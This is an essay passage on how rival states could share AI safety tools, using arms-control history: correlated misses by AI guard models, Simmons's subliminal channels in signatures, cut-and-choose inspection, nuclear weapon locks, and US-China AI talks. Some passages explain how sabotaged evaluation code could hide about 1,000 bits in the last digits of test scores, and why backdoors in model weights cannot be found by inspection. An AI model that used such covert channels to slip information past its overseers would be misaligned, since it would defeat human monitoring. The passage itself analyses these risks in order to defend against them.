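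B can measure how often both guards miss the same request by giving them the same 2,000 harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both should miss about 10 of them, whereas 50 joint misses would put the true rate nearer 2.5 percent. B can try to lower that rate by training its guard on a different base model and on examples written by its own staff. The test covers only ordinary mistakes, not a backdoor.

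People who share a job can fail together as well. In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson (2020) describes how American airmen mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber in 2007. Five successive checks should have stopped them. If each check failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail once in 100,000 times, but the airmen had come to rely on one another and had replaced the official procedure with their own checklist. B's staff could similarly become careless about their own guard if they know that A's is also running.

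### Simmons and the hidden message

Rivals who monitor an arms-control agreement must rely on equipment that one of them distrusts. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Gustavus Simmons worked on the mathematics of such systems at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

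Under the plan Anderson describes, the Americans would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos on giant trucks, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, and an American station would pass the report to Moscow. The Soviet Union feared that the Americans would forge reports, so each report needed a digital signature that only the sensor could produce. The Americans feared that the sensor would send more than the agreed answer. They insisted on being able to read every message, but they could not tell whether a signature hid extra information, because signatures look like random digits.

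Simmons realised that a signature could carry a hidden message. An authentication code, a simpler relative of a signature, shows how. The sender calculates a short number from the message and a secret key, and the receiver uses the same key to check it. If the code has 20 bits, a forger without the key has about a one in a million chance of guessing it. But the sensor's makers could use ten of those bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 silos, to send the silo's number, disguised with another key. Moscow would check the report with the other ten, and the Americans would still see 20 random-looking bits.

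Carrying the hidden message weakens protection against forgery, since a guess would now succeed once in 1,024 tries. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons gives the general rule that a code with r bits of authentication can carry a hidden message of l bits, which leaves r − l bits for authentication. He also showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

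Some signature systems make this easy because the signer chooses a random number for each signature. The sensor could try random numbers until the signature contained a chosen set of ten bits, which would take about 1,000 tries on average. The remedy is a signature system in which each message has only one valid signature.

The United States never used the plan. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the NSA accepted Simmons's method in theory but thought it would have been easy to prevent in practice. It also mentions a reader who doubts Simmons's account of the background, though the mathematics doesn't depend on that account.

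Evaluation code could hide messages in the same way. Suppose B agrees to run A's code on an isolated network and send A the scores for 300 tests, each to four decimal places. The last digit matters little to the results, so sabotaged code could use it to carry information. Each digit has ten possible values, or about 3.3 bits, so 300 of them could carry nearly 1,000 bits, more than enough for a password or an encryption key. B can close most of this channel by rounding the scores. B would be safer still if it recalculated them from the saved answers with its own program and sent A only those results.

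### Choosing one device and dismantling another

The same distrust arose over seismic sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Engineers would lower the sensors into a drill hole at the other country's test site and fill the hole with concrete. Anderson writes that each sensor package had to generate its own secret key after both countries had sealed it. Otherwise, a country could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that an official had defected with the key.

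But one country still had to build the sensors, and the other would suspect hidden functions. Researchers therefore proposed a procedure called cut and choose. One country builds several identical devices, and the other picks some at random to take apart and keeps one to use. The builder doesn't know in advance which device the other will keep.

Suppose A builds ten devices, and B uses one and dismantles some of the rest. If A sabotages m of the ten and B dismantles all nine others, sabotage succeeds only if m is 1 and B happens to keep that device, which has a 10 percent chance. If B dismantles just one, A has a chance of

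(m/10) × (10 − m)/9

of getting a sabotaged device into use without B finding another. This is highest when A sabotages five of the ten, at about 28 percent. The table assumes that A sabotages whatever number gives it the best chance.

| Devices B dismantles | Devices A sabotages | Chance that B unknowingly uses a sabotaged device | Chance that B finds sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
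| 4 | 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

Dismantling nine devices instead of four hardly improves B's odds of getting a clean one, but it makes B much more likely to discover sabotage. If A fears being caught, even a single inspection may deter it. If B dismantled 99 of 100 devices, the chance of successful sabotage would fall to 1 percent.

The calculation assumes that B's engineers would recognise sabotage. A change buried in a modern chip might escape them, and if A put the same change in all ten devices, random selection would not help. The calculation also assumes that A cannot alter the chosen device afterwards.

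This weakness is why the procedure doesn't work for model weights. B needs several copies of a sensor because dismantling one destroys it, and because A might have sabotaged only some of them. B can copy a model file as often as it likes and use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the copies are identical, so if one has a backdoor, they all do. But opening a copy reveals only numbers nobody can interpret, so having more copies doesn't help. Ten separately trained models wouldn't solve this either, since B couldn't tell which of them A had sabotaged. Random selection is still useful for physical equipment, such as the chips in a jointly run data centre, and for choosing which parts of a training run to repeat.

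### Locks for nuclear weapons

A rival may react differently to a design than to a finished device, as the history of nuclear-weapon locks shows. The United States began developing these locks, called permissive action links, in about 1961. President Kennedy's science adviser reported that hundreds of American weapons in allied countries were under only token guard, and Kennedy ordered technical controls on them. The early locks kept a weapon from arming until someone entered a code.

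The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs from which Soviet engineers could build their own locks, leaving American engineers no chance to hide anything in them. The Americans benefited too, because the locks would make it harder for a rogue Soviet officer to start a war. Anderson writes that the United States has at times offered such technology even to potentially hostile states, because preventing an accidental war seemed more valuable than secrecy.

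In November 2007, Sanger and Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington had debated whether to share permissive action links, which lock a weapon against unauthorized use, and had decided against it, partly for legal reasons. The Pakistanis, for their part, feared that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the Americans turn the weapons off. They had good reason to worry about finished locks even without evidence of a hidden switch, because a lock is designed to stop a weapon from working and someone else might be able to operate it.

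Pakistan reportedly accepted other help, including training and equipment for guarding its sites, and its officials have said they developed their own code locks. This division seems sensible because the American equipment around the weapons could be useful without being able to disable them.

A method for shutting down a dangerous AI system would raise the same fear. If A supplied it as finished software, B would have to consider whether A could also use it to shut down B's systems in a crisis. If A instead supplied a paper describing the method, B could build the switch itself and keep the only key.

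### Easier and harder ground for rivals

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety in which rivals might work together. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

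Verification here means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used. The countries can often limit it to claims they have already made, so inspectors need not learn anything else. One comparison is the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another with cameras of an agreed resolution. The country being flown over could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Similarly, country B could let country A's inspectors use B's computers to check a claim. Verification still carries risks, since inspectors who visit a data centre may learn about its security.

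Protocols are written procedures, such as those for reporting AI incidents or protecting model weights from theft. Writing them mostly means recording what both countries already know, and neither needs access to the other's systems. A could still push for rules that favor its own companies, as governments and firms have done with other technical standards. But B can read a proposed rule and object to it, which is much easier than finding a backdoor in a program.

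Besides tampering, a partner could use the computing resources in shared infrastructure for harmful projects. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluations for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers may expose knowledge that governments keep secret. They don't think countries should avoid these areas altogether, and they think general evaluation frameworks such as Inspect are less likely to reveal secrets.

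Their ranking seems right about direct access but less certain for verification, because a verification mechanism could contain a backdoor. A faulty safety test gives one country false confidence in a model, but a faulty verification mechanism could lead it to keep an agreement that its rival is breaking. That harm could be greater even if the sabotage were more difficult.

Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such mechanisms in public and paying bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. A bounty gives people a reason to read public code carefully. But a criminal or an intelligence agency might pay the finder more to keep quiet, and a government that found a flaw itself might rather exploit it than report it. Bounties also work best for code, protocols and hardware designs that outsiders can study. They would help much less with a verification tool that relied on a model's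 weights.

### The American and Chinese talks

The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has so far dealt with easier matters than sharing AI tools. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The channel carries messages between officials and doesn't require either country to install the other's software. The two governments had not yet publicly defined what counts as an incident when The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* previewed the November summit.

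The talks came closest to shared tools on 10 November, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech that he expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Best practices could be little more than documents, which would put them among Bucknall's protocols. Bessent did not mention exchanging evaluation code, guards or weights.

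Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump then announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

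None of these public accounts mentions a shared safety tool, though officials may have discussed one in private. The political conditions for one are poor. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit, and that Bessent afterwards described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as "dangerous".

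If the exchange of testing practices goes ahead, the two countries could agree on which dangers to test for and how to score the answers. Each could then write its own code and keep its most sensitive questions secret. Neither would have to run the other's code, though their results would be somewhat harder to compare directly.
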